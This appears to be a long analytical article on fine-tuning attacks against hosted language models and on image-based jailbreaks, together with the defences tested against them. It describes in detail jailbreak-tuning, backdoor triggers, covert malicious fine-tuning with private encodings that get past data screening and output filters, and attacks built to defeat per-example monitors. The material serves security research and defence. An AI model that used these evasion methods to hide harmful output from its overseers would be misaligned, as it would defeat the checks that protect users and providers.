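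Providers can also test the finished model. When Microsoft previewed GPT-4 fine-tuning in May 2024, it introduced automated checks on the training data and the resulting models' outputs, according to a company blog post by AliciaFrame (2024). OpenAI made fine-tuning of its newer GPT-4o generally available that August and said it would run automated safety tests on customers' models continuously and monitor how they were used.

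Such tests catch the accidental damage described above, as well as crude attacks. They are weaker against backdoors, hidden triggers that switch on behaviour the model otherwise does not show. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless a secret phrase was present. The model gave harmful answers to 4.2% of requests in an ordinary safety test, and to 63.3% when the phrase was included. A tester who doesn't know the phrase has little chance of finding it.

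The tests also cause trouble for honest customers. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer complained that a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini had failed OpenAI's tests, although an earlier model with the same dataset and settings had passed. The dataset was about planning data analysis. A reply in the thread said that OpenAI had changed its system to stop this from happening again.

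### FAR.AI's tests in 2025

By 2025 these checks had stopped the early attacks, but not newer ones. In February, *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025) reported FAR.AI's tests of the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then let customers fine-tune: GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro. FAR.AI also tested an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

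In a method called "jailbreak-tuning", an attacker trains a model to give in to one particular jailbreak, then uses that jailbreak in every request. The researchers who developed it scored the models' answers with StrongREJECT, a test of 60 harmful requests. A refusal scores zero, and other answers score higher if they are specific and convincing. Before jailbreak-tuning, the models refused almost everything, and the highest score was 6%. Afterwards, every model scored above 80%.

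The full study, *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), followed in July and added several models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The strongest kind of jailbreak-tuning came close to the maximum score of 1 on all of them. Training GPT-4o on harmful examples alone gave a score of only about 0.35, and several well-known jailbreaks used without fine-tuning stayed below 0.6 on every model. A training run on the commercial services cost $50 on average and took 1.5 to 4 hours. OpenAI's service and the Amazon service that offered Claude screened the training data, while Google's Vertex AI did not.

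Murphy and colleagues do not know why adding a jailbreak makes such a difference. In February they suggested that it concentrates the training on one weak point. This would fit the earlier finding about the first few tokens, though nobody has shown that the two are the same effect. They also found jailbreaks that worked better as plain prompts tended to work better in training. Developers might be able to predict which fine-tuning attacks to prepare for by testing jailbreaks in chat, but the correlation is based on few data points.

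Newer models often seemed more vulnerable. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, was much easier to corrupt than Gemini 1.5 Flash when only a small part of the training data was harmful. This is worrying if it holds generally, because it would mean that refusal training was not becoming harder to remove as models improved. But the evidence is thin and comes from a handful of models that differ in many ways besides age. The strongest attack also scores near the maximum on all of them, so its results can't be used to tell which are more vulnerable. If newer models are more vulnerable, a plausible explanation is that better models learn faster from a few examples, including harmful ones.

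### Should every fine-tunable model count as unguarded?

Murphy and colleagues conclude that releasing a fine-tunable model amounts to releasing its "evil twin", a model with the same abilities and no safeguards. They want developers to test what a model can do before safety training, and to assess its risks assuming it will help with anything. They argue that a fine-tunable model is too dangerous to release if the unguarded version would be. Stanford HAI had argued in its brief for lawmakers that fine-tuning services bring closed models closer in risk to open ones, so regulation should depend less on the distinction between the two.

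The comparison with open models goes too far in one respect, because the developer of a closed model keeps control of it. Someone who downloads an open model's weights can run it without any filter, and the publisher cannot take it back. A fine-tuned GPT-4o stays on OpenAI's computers, where the company can screen its answers, watch the account and shut the model down. OpenAI later decided to close its fine-tuning service altogether. In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that a simple filter on the models' answers would have stopped their attacks on the closed models. They took the lack of such a filter as a sign that developers were "barely" trying.

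Their scores also measure a model's willingness to answer better than the danger of its answers, because StrongREJECT does not check whether an answer is correct. One version of the DeepSeek model scored over 93%, but when Murphy and colleagues read its answers, they found that the quality had dropped sharply. Most of the OpenAI models, however, kept their scores on a general knowledge test after jailbreak-tuning, so the attack may not make them less capable. Companies also did not always offer their strongest model for fine-tuning. Anthropic's strongest fine-tunable model was Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest of its generation and much weaker than the company's best system.

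These objections weaken the claim that fine-tunable models have no effective safeguards, but not the case for testing the models without refusals. Developers can use such a test to learn how much depends on the remaining safeguards. For a hosted model, the most important of these is the filter on its answers, which fine-tuning does not alter. But disguised answers can get past the filter, and in 2024 researchers had already trained GPT-4 to produce them.

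## Covert malicious fine-tuning of GPT-4

While GPT-4 fine-tuning was still closed to ordinary customers, OpenAI let some outside researchers try to break it as part of its red-teaming programme. In *Covert Malicious Finetuning*, Halawi, Wei and colleagues (2024) describe an attack that got past OpenAI's screening of training data and three further checks that the researchers tried themselves. Three of the six researchers, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, had proposed mismatched generalisation the year before.

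The attack teaches GPT-4 a new, private way of writing. The attacker can then send harmful requests in that form and get harmful answers in the same form, which look meaningless or innocent to anyone who does not know the scheme. Simpler attacks, such as training on ten harmful examples, changed how the model answered everyone, so a provider could find the damage by asking a few harmful questions. After this attack, the model still refuses harmful requests in ordinary English, so the provider would have to ask in the private form to find the damage.

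The disguise has to be private because a filter can read any widely known one. Halawi and colleagues put 520 harmful requests into two well-known disguises and sent them to a version of GPT-4 that had not been fine-tuned. It gave harmful answers to 8 of the requests in one disguise and 177 in the other, and refused most of the rest. When the researchers put harmful answers into the same disguises and used GPT-4 as a filter, it recognised more than 99% of them. Fine-tuning gives one copy of the model an ability that the filtering copy lacks, so an attacker can deliberately create the gap between model and safeguard that Wei and colleagues had warned about.

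### One request and four checks

Data screening would catch plainly written training examples of harmful help, such as help with phishing emails, which trick people into handing over their passwords. OpenAI's service ran a moderation model over every training example and rejected the dataset if the model flagged any of them. When Halawi and colleagues submitted their harmful data undisguised, the service flagged 99% of it and rejected the job. The service accepted the disguised dataset, which under that rule means the moderation model flagged none of its examples.

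The next obstacle is safety training, in which the provider mixes refusals into the customer's data. But a model can learn to refuse a plain request for a phishing email and answer a disguised one, as with a backdoor, because the two don't conflict. Halawi and colleagues inferred this from their own training runs, which produced a model that refused harmful requests in plain English and complied with disguised ones. They did not test it with safety examples chosen by OpenAI.

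The provider can then test the finished model, which refuses to write a phishing email and also refuses a standard list of harmful requests. One version of the attack produced a model that gave harmful answers to 40 of 520 plain-English requests, compared with 3 for the original GPT-4, and a provider comparing the two would probably have noticed. The final version gave no harmful answers to plain-English requests.

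An output filter is the last chance to stop the phishing email. The attacker has already sent the disguised request, and the model has written its answer in the same disguise. The filter usually lets the answer through because it can't decode the text or because the text seems to be about something else.

Halawi and colleagues tested several defences, but only the data screening was OpenAI's own. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) report in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* that OpenAI ran safety checks on fine-tuned GPT-4o models but not on fine-tuned GPT-4 models. Halawi and colleagues used a public list of harmful requests in place of that check, and GPT-4 itself in place of an output filter. Their results are therefore strong evidence about OpenAI's data screening but weaker evidence about the other defences, because a provider might have built better versions of them.

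The four checks share a weakness because they all deal with text in forms that the provider already understands, which do not include the private writing. A disguise that defeats one check is therefore likely to defeat the rest, and a fifth check of the same kind would add little. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still describes the attack as evading the full chain of defences. That is fair for the checks of 2024, but researchers have since built others.

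### Results on 520 requests

The test requests came from a public list that Zou and colleagues compiled for their 2023 attack. GPT-4 classified each answer as harmful, a refusal or neither. The table shows counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Form of the request | What the judge read | Answers judged harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched GPT-4 | Plain | The answer | 3 (0.6%) |
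| Attacked GPT-4 | Plain | The answer | 0 (0%) |
| Untouched GPT-4 | Disguised | The answer as written | 20 (3.8%) |
| Attacked GPT-4 | Disguised | The answer as written | 22 (4.2%) |
| Attacked GPT-4 | Disguised | The answer after decoding | 517 (99.4%) |

The attacked model refused 520 plain requests, compared with 517 for the original model. A provider that checked only whether fine-tuning had weakened these refusals would have seen a small improvement in safety.

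The GPT-4 filter was close to useless for detecting harm in the disguised answers. It flagged 22 answers from the attacked model, but also 20 from untouched GPT-4, which had never learned the private writing and was probably not giving harmful help in it. Most of those 20 flags therefore look like false alarms.

The GPT-4 filter was somewhat more useful for detecting strange text. It labelled 474 of the attacked model's 520 disguised answers as neither harmful nor a refusal. A provider could block whatever its filter cannot understand, but honest customers may have good reasons to fine-tune a model on unusual text, such as protein sequences or a rare language. Blocking strange text also would not have stopped a second version of the attack, which Halawi and colleagues built so that its messages passed for ordinary English. After decoding, 95.1% of its answers were harmful, and the filter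 flagged 9% of them before decoding.

The researchers took one answer per request, at a setting that makes the model produce its most likely wording, so repeated tries did not inflate the 99.4%. But the figure includes at least one useless answer, a statement that the model had created a website promoting racism, which it had no means of doing. The result also comes from one list of requests and one model, a version of GPT-4 from June 2023.

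Later work suggests that the attack is not limited to GPT-4. Youstra and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, reproduced it on Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, using seven ways of disguising harmful material. OpenAI's moderation tool caught at most 0.2% of the harmful material for each method.

### The cost in ability

GPT-4 was less accurate when it used encoded text. Halawi and colleagues tested it on 1,172 multiple-choice questions about common-sense knowledge. The original model answered 96.4% correctly in plain English, while the fine-tuned model answered 75.3% correctly in encoded text.

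Whether this loss matters depends on what other models the attacker could use. Llama 2 70B, a leading open model at the time, scored 57.4% in plain English, so an attacker would have done better with the covertly fine-tuned GPT-4. But GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 85.2%, and Qi and colleagues had already removed most of its refusals cheaply, without any disguise. If that attack left the model's abilities intact, covert fine-tuning of GPT-4 was worth the effort mainly where a provider had started blocking the simpler method.

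The loss also varied with the disguise. With the second version of the attack, the model scored 84.3% on the same questions, nearly level with GPT-3.5 Turbo. But multiple-choice questions need only short answers. A model that makes occasional mistakes in an unfamiliar form of writing may do much worse on a long set of instructions, where the mistakes add up, and the study did not test this.

### Are abler models more exposed?

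The same attack, which requires the model to learn the private writing, failed on GPT-3.5 Turbo. After equivalent training, the model answered only 26.0% of the disguised questions correctly, which is close to chance. Halawi and colleagues concluded that more capable models may be more vulnerable because they can learn a wider variety of tasks from fewer examples.

Two models from one company are weak evidence of a trend, but Youstra and colleagues found more support for it. Small open models also failed to learn the disguised writing, and the gap between a model's performance on plain and disguised text shrank as models grew. They caution that the trend may not hold for stronger models or harder tasks.

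Bowen and colleagues tested a related claim on 24 open models from eight families, ranging from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). They trained each model on data of which at most 2% was harmful. Larger models generally picked up the bad behaviour faster. This relationship was statistically significant for harmful answers and political bias, but not for a hidden trigger that made the model write insecure code. In Google's Gemma 2 family, the larger versions were probably less affected, though the smallest version may simply have been unusually weak. None of the training data was in a private form of writing, so the study supports the idea that larger models learn bad behaviour more readily, but does not show that they are more exposed to covert attacks.

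The inference also doesn't account for improvements in the defender's checking models. Covert fine-tuning needs a form of writing that the attacked model can learn from training but the checker cannot decipher. In 2024, GPT-4 could not decipher either version of the writing from 25 examples. In October 2025, *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 could decipher both from the training data, though not reliably.

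A disguise must also be simple enough for the attacked model to use. Youstra and colleagues dropped two complex disguises because their model could not produce harmful answers in them. A more capable model can use more complex disguises, though simple ones will not get past a more capable checker. A provider is therefore better protected if it checks its customers' models with a stronger model than with a small moderation tool, which most providers used in 2024. But training on thousands of examples usually teaches a model more than reading a few dozen does, so the attacked model may still learn some disguises that the checker cannot read.

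### Asking the compromised model

The attacked model could read its own disguised answers. When Halawi and colleagues asked it to judge its 520 answers, it flagged 516 (99.2%). GPT-4 without the malicious fine-tuning had flagged 22.

A model that called everything harmful would have done just as well on that test, because nearly every answer was harmful. A second, more informative test used answers from another version of the model, which had learned the private writing but had received no harmful training. That version gave harmful answers to 25.8% of the disguised requests and refused almost all the others. The attacked model's verdicts on these answers agreed with GPT-4's verdicts on the decoded text in 95% of cases. Flagging everything would have produced only about 26% agreement. The attack had made the model willing to give harmful answers without taking away its ability to recognise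 them.

In the same comparison, GPT-4 still refused about three-quarters of the requests, even though they were written in a form its safety training could not have included. Mismatched generalisation alone therefore accounts for roughly a quarter of the attack's success rate, and the harmful training accounts for the rest.

Youstra and colleagues tried a similar self-check on their seven disguises, and it caught between 87% and 99.9% of the harmful requests. However, they told the model to treat disguised text as suspicious and did not test the check on disguised harmless messages, so the model may have been recognising the disguise more than the harm.

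Both studies acknowledge that the attacker chose the training data for the model that judges its own answers. The same training could teach the model to call those answers safe or to refuse to assess them. Neither study tested a model trained to do this, so the high detection rates apply only to attackers who did not expect the check. If a model flags its own answers, the provider has good reason to investigate, but the absence of flags is only weak evidence that the model is safe.

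### Other proposed defences

Halawi and colleagues suggested having an unmodified model study the whole training set and decipher the encoded text, which GPT-4 could not do at the time. They warned that the dataset might contain text designed to manipulate the model reading it. They also suggested an activation probe, reasoning that a model writing about bombs must represent bombs internally, even when it writes in code. They could not try this because OpenAI does not release GPT-4's weights. Another possibility was to change the training method so that harmful changes collect in a part of the model that the provider can later remove.

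None of these defenses was ready in 2024, and the researchers expected attackers to adapt to whichever ones providers adopted. Davies, Winsor and colleagues later got past OpenAI's detection again with harmless-looking data (*Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs*, 2025). As a compromise, Halawi and colleagues proposed restricting who can fine-tune models far more capable than the open ones, for example to trusted partners, and monitoring how customers behave.

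Halawi and colleagues did not test monitoring across all of an account's messages, which might catch more attackers than checking each message separately. If a filter flags 4.2% of disguised answers, and the flags are independent, an attacker who sends 50 disguised requests has about an 88% chance of triggering at least one flag. A provider could investigate accounts with several flags if ordinary customers trigger far fewer.

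They gave OpenAI more than 90 days' notice before publishing. In their paper, presented at a conference in July 2024, they noted that outsiders could not yet carry out the attack because only trusted commercial partners could fine-tune GPT-4. The next month, OpenAI opened fine-tuning of GPT-4o to customers generally. In 2025, Egler and colleagues repeated both versions of the attack through OpenAI's service, along with other attacks, in tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

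## Defending fine-tuning services, and OpenAI's withdrawal of its own

By early 2025, providers defended their fine-tuning services mainly with pointwise checks, which examine training examples and the finished model's answers one at a time. In February 2025, Davies and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, argued that such checks cannot secure a fine-tuning service, however capable the model that runs them. Researchers have since tried defences that examine the whole dataset, the model's internal state or the change in its weights. These catch attacks that pointwise checks miss, but few of the studies included attacks designed to beat the defence. OpenAI began closing its own fine-tuning service in May 2026 and said its reasons had to do with demand.

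### The limit of checking one example at a time

Davies and colleagues make two assumptions. The first is that providers allow some harmless requests that contain harmful text. OpenAI's published rules for its models, for instance, let them translate, summarise or classify such text. The second is that a model can naturally give the same harmless answer in several ways. An attacker can then train the model so that its choice among them carries information. Every training example is something an honest customer might have submitted, with an answer the original model might have written.

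Suppose two neighbours agree that "good morning" means a parcel has arrived and "hello" means it has not. Someone who overhears one greeting learns nothing, because both greetings are ordinary, but they could work out the code by comparing a month of greetings with when the parcels came.

Suppose a detector flags example x with probability d(x). The share of attack examples it flags is the average of d(x) over those examples, and its false-alarm rate is the average over honest ones. If the attacker's examples individually look just like a certain kind of honest example, the average over honest examples of that kind equals the average over attack examples, whatever d is. A detector that catches half the attack examples must also flag half the honest examples of that kind.

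Davies and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-4o through OpenAI's service, which accepted their data. They asked it multiple-choice questions about improvised explosives and copyright violation, which it would normally refuse to answer. Under each of two versions of the attack, GPT-4o answered 98.4% of the explosives questions correctly. The researchers then added two monitors of their own, one for violations of OpenAI's rules and one for anything suspicious. The two versions still scored 96.7% and 82.0%.

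The monitors cut the scores of the two covert attacks that Halawi and colleagues had published in 2024 to 16.4% and 34.4%, mostly because disguised text looks odd. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024, could decode those disguises. Davies and colleagues argued that a defender who only checks examples one at a time cannot keep up by building better monitors, because their own attack leaves nothing odd to find.

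Providers could drop the first assumption and refuse any request that contains harmful text, but that would shut out honest customers such as companies that moderate online forums. Banning such text only from the training data did not stop the attack, which still scored between 69% and 97% with both monitors running.

The attack is less alarming in practice than in theory. A choice among four options carries at most two bits of information, so extracting a page of instructions this way would take a great many exchanges. Davies and colleagues discussed an extension to free text but did not test it. Their test sets were small, with 61 questions on explosives and 39 on copyright. They published the attack to show the limits of a common defence and did not consider it the most practical one available.

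The argument does not rule out defences that examine more than one example at a time. The link between harmful questions and harmless answers is present in the dataset as a whole. But Davies and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini could still learn from a fainter version of this pattern, with little loss of accuracy. They did not test whether a dataset-wide detector would have found the fainter version. They also warned that looking for harm spread over many innocent-looking steps requires expensive audits and tends to raise false alarms.

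### Guarding the answer as the model writes it

Some defences act after fine-tuning, while the model is answering. *No, of Course I Can!* (Kazdan, Puri and colleagues, 2026) showed that a provider can block attacks that change only the first few tokens of a reply. A model with intact refusal training writes those tokens, and the customer's model writes the rest.

Kazdan and colleagues also showed how to defeat this defence by training models to refuse a harmful request first and then comply, so a safe opening no longer protected the rest of the reply. The answers evaded output filters as well. The attack succeeded 57% of the time against GPT-4o and 72% against Claude Haiku. OpenAI paid the researchers a $2,000 bug bounty, and Anthropic acknowledged the vulnerability.

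Activation probes depend less on how an answer is worded. Youstra and colleagues tested them against covert malicious fine-tuning in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*. Their benchmark, CIFR, contains both benign and malicious fine-tuning jobs, so a defence cannot do well by blocking everything. The benign jobs train models on general question answering, protein science or a stronger model's answers. The malicious jobs are their seven versions of the covert attack.

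The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 3.1 70B for each job and trained a single probe on the internal states of several copies. They trained the probe on four of the disguises and left out three, one of which belonged to a family not represented in the four. The probe detected all the harmful test requests in the four disguises used in training and between 96.8% and 99.5% of those in the other three. On the honest models, it correctly classified at least 99.6% of requests, which included both ordinary and openly harmful ones.

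For comparison, the researchers told a Claude model to watch for encoded messages and gave it examples. It caught all the messages in five of the encodings, but only 80.7% in one and 45.8% in another. It was also right only 83.0% of the time on one of the benign models. A monitor that reads text can therefore perform very well on some encodings and still miss many messages in one it doesn't recognise.

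The probe also needed broad training. A version trained only on plain text did poorly on disguised requests, and adding one family of disguises to its training data improved it sharply. This resembles mismatched generalisation, but the gap is in the safeguard's training rather than the model's. Youstra and colleagues also removed the pattern the probe relied on, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated the process. Each of the first hundred or so patterns identified harm almost perfectly. An attacker who suppressed one pattern might therefore leave many others intact, but a provider with a single probe could miss harm that shows up in those other patterns.

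It is less clear that the probe was detecting harm. For the malicious models, the test included only harmful disguised requests, so a probe that reacted to any disguised text would have scored just as well. The distinction might not matter much to a provider, since few honest customers write in a private code, but it would matter to customers who work with unusual text that the probe had not seen. The study also included no adaptive attacks, and it left the method of Davies and colleagues for later work. *Trojan-Speak* (2026) reports that classifiers alone did not stop an attacker with fine-tuning access, and that activation probes did better.

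### Inspecting the model before release

A provider can also compare the fine-tuned model with the original before letting the customer use it. *CANARY* (2026) argues that harmful fine-tuning detectably changes a model's internal states before it affects the answers. Comparing those states would help when only 1% to 5% of the training data is harmful, because ordinary tests of the model's answers may then detect nothing.

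In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) looked for backdoors by comparing a model's weights, internal states and outputs before and after fine-tuning. Their best method translated the difference in weights into a ranked list of words. A word that named the backdoor appeared among the first ten in 11 of 12 settings. Methods based on outputs or internal states failed easily when the attacker trained the model to hide the backdoor from them. Comparing weights still worked against that attack, but no method resisted both of the attacks they tried.

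Egler and colleagues gave the inspection to an AI agent. Their auditor, built on Claude Sonnet 4, receives the training data, the original model and the fine-tuned model. It can read individual examples, have other models summarise the whole dataset, query both models, run a standard test of 330 harmful requests, and write code. After about 20 steps it gives the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10, and the provider decides what score should raise an alarm.

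Unlike a standard test, the auditor can adapt its questions to the dataset. Most of the attacked models look fairly safe in such a test, but the auditor can often infer from the training examples how the attacker meant to use the model, then try that on both the original and the fine-tuned model. If the original gives a confused answer and the fine-tuned model gives harmful help, the auditor has strong evidence that the fine-tuning job is an attack.

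The researchers tested the auditor on eight attacks that had passed OpenAI's checks, including both versions of the covert attack on GPT-4, the attack by Kazdan and colleagues, a backdoor, and a dataset in which only 1% of the examples were harmful. They also tested it on five harmless jobs, some chosen to be difficult, such as training in Kashmiri and lessons about insecure code. With each set of tools, the auditor examined every model 20 times, making 160 audits of malicious jobs and 100 of harmless ones.

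The table gives the share of malicious audits that raised an alarm when the researchers set the threshold to allow a given rate of false alarms.

| What the auditor could use | 0% false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safety test only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and questions to both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
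| The same, plus a safety test it could adapt | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, plus dataset summaries | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| The same, plus code (all tools) | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

With all the tools, the auditor detected each attack at least some of the time. Summaries of the whole dataset helped it find the harmful 1%, which it tended to miss when it sampled single examples. It did worst on a model trained on number sequences that a misbehaving model had produced. Those sequences contained no visible sign of harm.

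The study's headline result, a 56.2% detection rate at 1% false alarms, is fragile. In the table, adding summaries reduced detection from 47.7% to 4.2%, and adding code raised it to 56.2%. The auditor's ability to tell malicious jobs from harmless ones cannot have changed that much, because detection at 5% false alarms stayed between 57.6% and 60.1%. With only 100 harmless audits, a 1% rate means one false alarm, so a couple of unusually high scores for harmless jobs can move the threshold and change the detection rate.

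### What a 1% false-alarm rate means

When attacks are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can flag far more honest jobs than malicious ones. OpenAI said in April 2024 that its customers had trained hundreds of thousands of models in about eight months. Suppose a provider receives 100,000 jobs, of which 100 are malicious. At the rates above, the auditor would catch about 56 of the malicious jobs, but it would also flag 1% of the 99,900 honest jobs, or 999.

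The provider then has 1,055 alarms, of which about one in nineteen is real. In general, the chance that an alarm is real is db / [db + f(1 − b)], where b is the share of jobs that are malicious, d is the share of malicious jobs the auditor catches, and f is the share of harmless jobs it wrongly flags. That chance is 5.3% when one job in a thousand is malicious, and it would rise to 86% with the same auditor if one job in ten were.

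Nobody outside the companies knows how common malicious jobs are, and the 1% false-alarm rate is also uncertain. One false alarm in 100 audits is statistically compatible with a true rate from about 0.03% to 5.4%, which in the example means between about 25 and 5,400 false alarms. Even this range is too narrow, because the 100 audits covered only five datasets and the researchers chose the threshold after seeing the scores. But they deliberately picked some difficult honest jobs, and ordinary ones might cause fewer false alarms.

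A provider could send flagged jobs to a person or a second audit instead of rejecting them all, which is manageable for about a thousand jobs if the provider is willing to pay. Egler and colleagues tried a version in which another agent reviewed ten separate audits and investigated further if necessary. Using only the training data and questions to the models, this method caught 49.4% of attacks without a false alarm, compared with 5.6% for a single audit, but it takes at least eleven times as many audits.

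Repeating the audit will not remove every false alarm, because some point to real problems. For example, the Kashmiri model sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were not very useful. Such a warning could help an honest customer who had accidentally weakened the model's refusals, but it also makes it harder to tell a malicious job from a careless one. A determined auditor can probably jailbreak a harmless model too.

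Egler and colleagues tried to distract the auditor and failed, but they thought a skilled attacker might succeed, or might jailbreak the auditor through the dataset. They concluded that the system was not ready for use because attackers could still often evade it. A more capable auditor would probably do better than Claude Sonnet 4, which dates from 2025. The eight attacks did not include the one by Davies and colleagues that had exposed the limit of pointwise checks, so neither the auditor nor the CIFR probe was tested against it.

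### Making refusals harder to train away

Providers could also strengthen the model itself. *Surgery* (2026) sorts defences according to whether they act during pretraining, during safety training, during the customer's fine-tuning, or afterwards. *Antibody* (2026) is designed for fine-tuning services, where the provider controls both the safety training and the customer's fine-tuning. It makes refusals more resistant in advance, then changes how much weight the customer's examples carry. But its threat model is an attacker who submits harmful requests with compliant answers, and covert attacks avoid data that is so easy to recognise.

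Several methods train the model against simulated attacks. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes one called PATCHER, which first fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data and records the change in the weights, δ. It then trains the original weights, θ, to minimise αL(θ + δ) + (1 − α)L(θ), where L is the penalty for failing to give safe answers and α sets the balance between the two terms. The model is thus trained to answer safely both before and after an attack. PATCHER reuses each δ for many training steps, which frees computation for simulating longer attacks.

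In one test on a small open model, PATCHER reduced the attack success rate from 56.0% with ordinary safety training to 18.2%. When the attacker used a different dataset, the rate fell only from 76.1% to 71.4%.

In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) examined how long such resistance lasts. They surveyed 15 defences and found two main strategies. Some defences try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour, while others try to make it lose its general abilities if it does. The researchers then applied six of the defences to four open models and trained each on harmful data at three speeds, for 72 runs in all.

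Every run made the model more harmful, by an average of 0.372 on the StrongREJECT scale from 0 to 1. With Llama 3.1 at the highest speed, the defended models finished within 0.013 of the undefended one. However, one defence kept harmfulness low on one model, and some attacks succeeded only by making the model less capable. Zloczower and colleagues concluded that current defences delay harmful fine-tuning more than they prevent it.

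Their attackers had the model's weights and could train for as long as they liked. A company that runs a fine-tuning service can cap the length of training, inspect the result and refuse to release it. A defence that only delays an attack may therefore be more useful there, though the company would still need other safeguards. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* found that defences built for one stage of fine-tuning rarely stop attacks from another.

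### OpenAI closes its service

OpenAI is withdrawing its self-serve fine-tuning in three steps, according to its *Deprecations* page. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On 2 July it also stopped accepting them from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027.

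Models that customers have already trained keep running until OpenAI retires the models they are based on. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the smaller versions of both, along with their fine-tuned copies, on 14 January 2027. A customer who trains GPT-4o just before the January deadline for training will be able to use the result for little more than a week. OpenAI had scheduled the removal of fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, the models in the first published attacks, for 23 October 2026.

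OpenAI's official notice gives no reason for the withdrawal, safety or otherwise. In an email to developers, quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026), the company said that newer models follow instructions and formats much better and that prompting is now cheaper and faster. As a result, it wrote, "we're seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning." This is plausible, since many customers used fine-tuning to get a particular style or format. The cost of securing the service may also have contributed to the decision, but OpenAI has not said so, and the withdrawal is not evidence that the attacks forced OpenAI to withdraw it.

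Whatever OpenAI's motive, the withdrawal closes off fine-tuning attacks through its own platform, where researchers carried out many of the published ones. Sawers reported in May 2026 that customers could still fine-tune Google's Gemini models through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock.

OpenAI's models also remained available for fine-tuning through Microsoft. In a company blog post, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), Microsoft said existing customers could keep training GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini until at least the end of September 2026. It planned to keep the fine-tuned models running until 31 March 2027, about eleven weeks after OpenAI's shutdown date. For GPT-4.1, it promised a further year of use after training ends.

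## Image inputs

A provider can restrict or close a fine-tuning service, but anyone who uses a modern chatbot can upload a picture. OpenAI gave early users access to GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that reads images, in March 2023 and announced a broad release that September. Two groups of researchers had already published attacks in June, using altered pictures to make models produce text they had been trained to avoid. The researchers attacked open models because the public could not yet use GPT-4V.

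### How a model reads a picture

A language model cuts text into tokens and looks up each one in a table to get its embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) describe in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* how open vision-language models added pictures to this scheme. An image encoder, a network already trained to recognise what pictures show, converts the picture into lists of numbers. A smaller network converts those lists into the same form as token embeddings, and the language model processes the picture and the words together. In MiniGPT-4, an open model from 2023, a picture takes up the space of 32 tokens. OpenAI had not disclosed how GPT-4 handled images.

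An attacker's program can replace one text token with another, but it can't adjust a token slightly, so it has to try many replacements to find one that helps. An image is almost continuous, because the program can make any pixel a little brighter or darker. An image can also produce embeddings that don't correspond to any word.

If the program has the model's weights, it can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the probability of a chosen answer. Let gᵢ be the effect per unit of change in the i-th number in the picture, and let δᵢ be the change to that number. The total effect is roughly Σ gᵢδᵢ. If no number may change by more than ε, the largest possible total is ε Σ |gᵢ|. A small picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so changes too small to see can add up to a large effect. The approximation holds only for small steps, so the program recalculates after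 each one.

This method comes from older research on image recognition. An adversarial example is an input designed to make a neural network fail, such as a photograph of a panda with faint changes that lead a classifier to label it as another animal. By 2023, researchers had studied such examples for about a decade without finding a general defence. A vision-language model can write anything, so an attacker can aim for much more harmful results than the wrong label a classifier would give.

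### Three ways to attack with a picture

Attacks that use altered images developed directly from adversarial examples. A program adjusts the pixels until the picture makes the model more likely to comply with a harmful request, which the attacker usually types as ordinary text. The changes can be too small to notice, but they only need to be if the attacker wants to deceive someone else. A user attacking a chatbot directly can upload a picture that looks like static.

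Other attacks write the request in the image as visible text, which requires no access to the weights and no tuning. They are a case of mismatched generalisation if the model's refusal training did not cover text in images.

An attacker can also split a request between the picture and the words. In the earlier example of a model trained never to reveal the endings of detective novels, a reader could upload a photograph of a book's cover and type "Who did it?" The text filter would check only a vague question and the image filter only a book cover, so there would be no grounds for either to block the request. Only a safeguard that checks the picture and the words together can recognise that the reader is asking for the ending.

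### Altered images against open models

Carlini and colleagues first tried two existing programs that search for harmful text inputs. Against Vicuna, an open chatbot with some safety training, the better program succeeded at most 8% of the time. To check whether this meant Vicuna was robust, they tested the programs on a simpler model, using problems they knew had a solution. The better program solved only 11.1% of them, so its low success rate against Vicuna was weak evidence that Vicuna was safe.

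The researchers' altered pictures made all four vision-language models they attacked produce a chosen offensive phrase every time. That is much easier than getting accurate help with a crime. One of the models did give criminal advice, but the advice was poor, probably because the model was not very capable.

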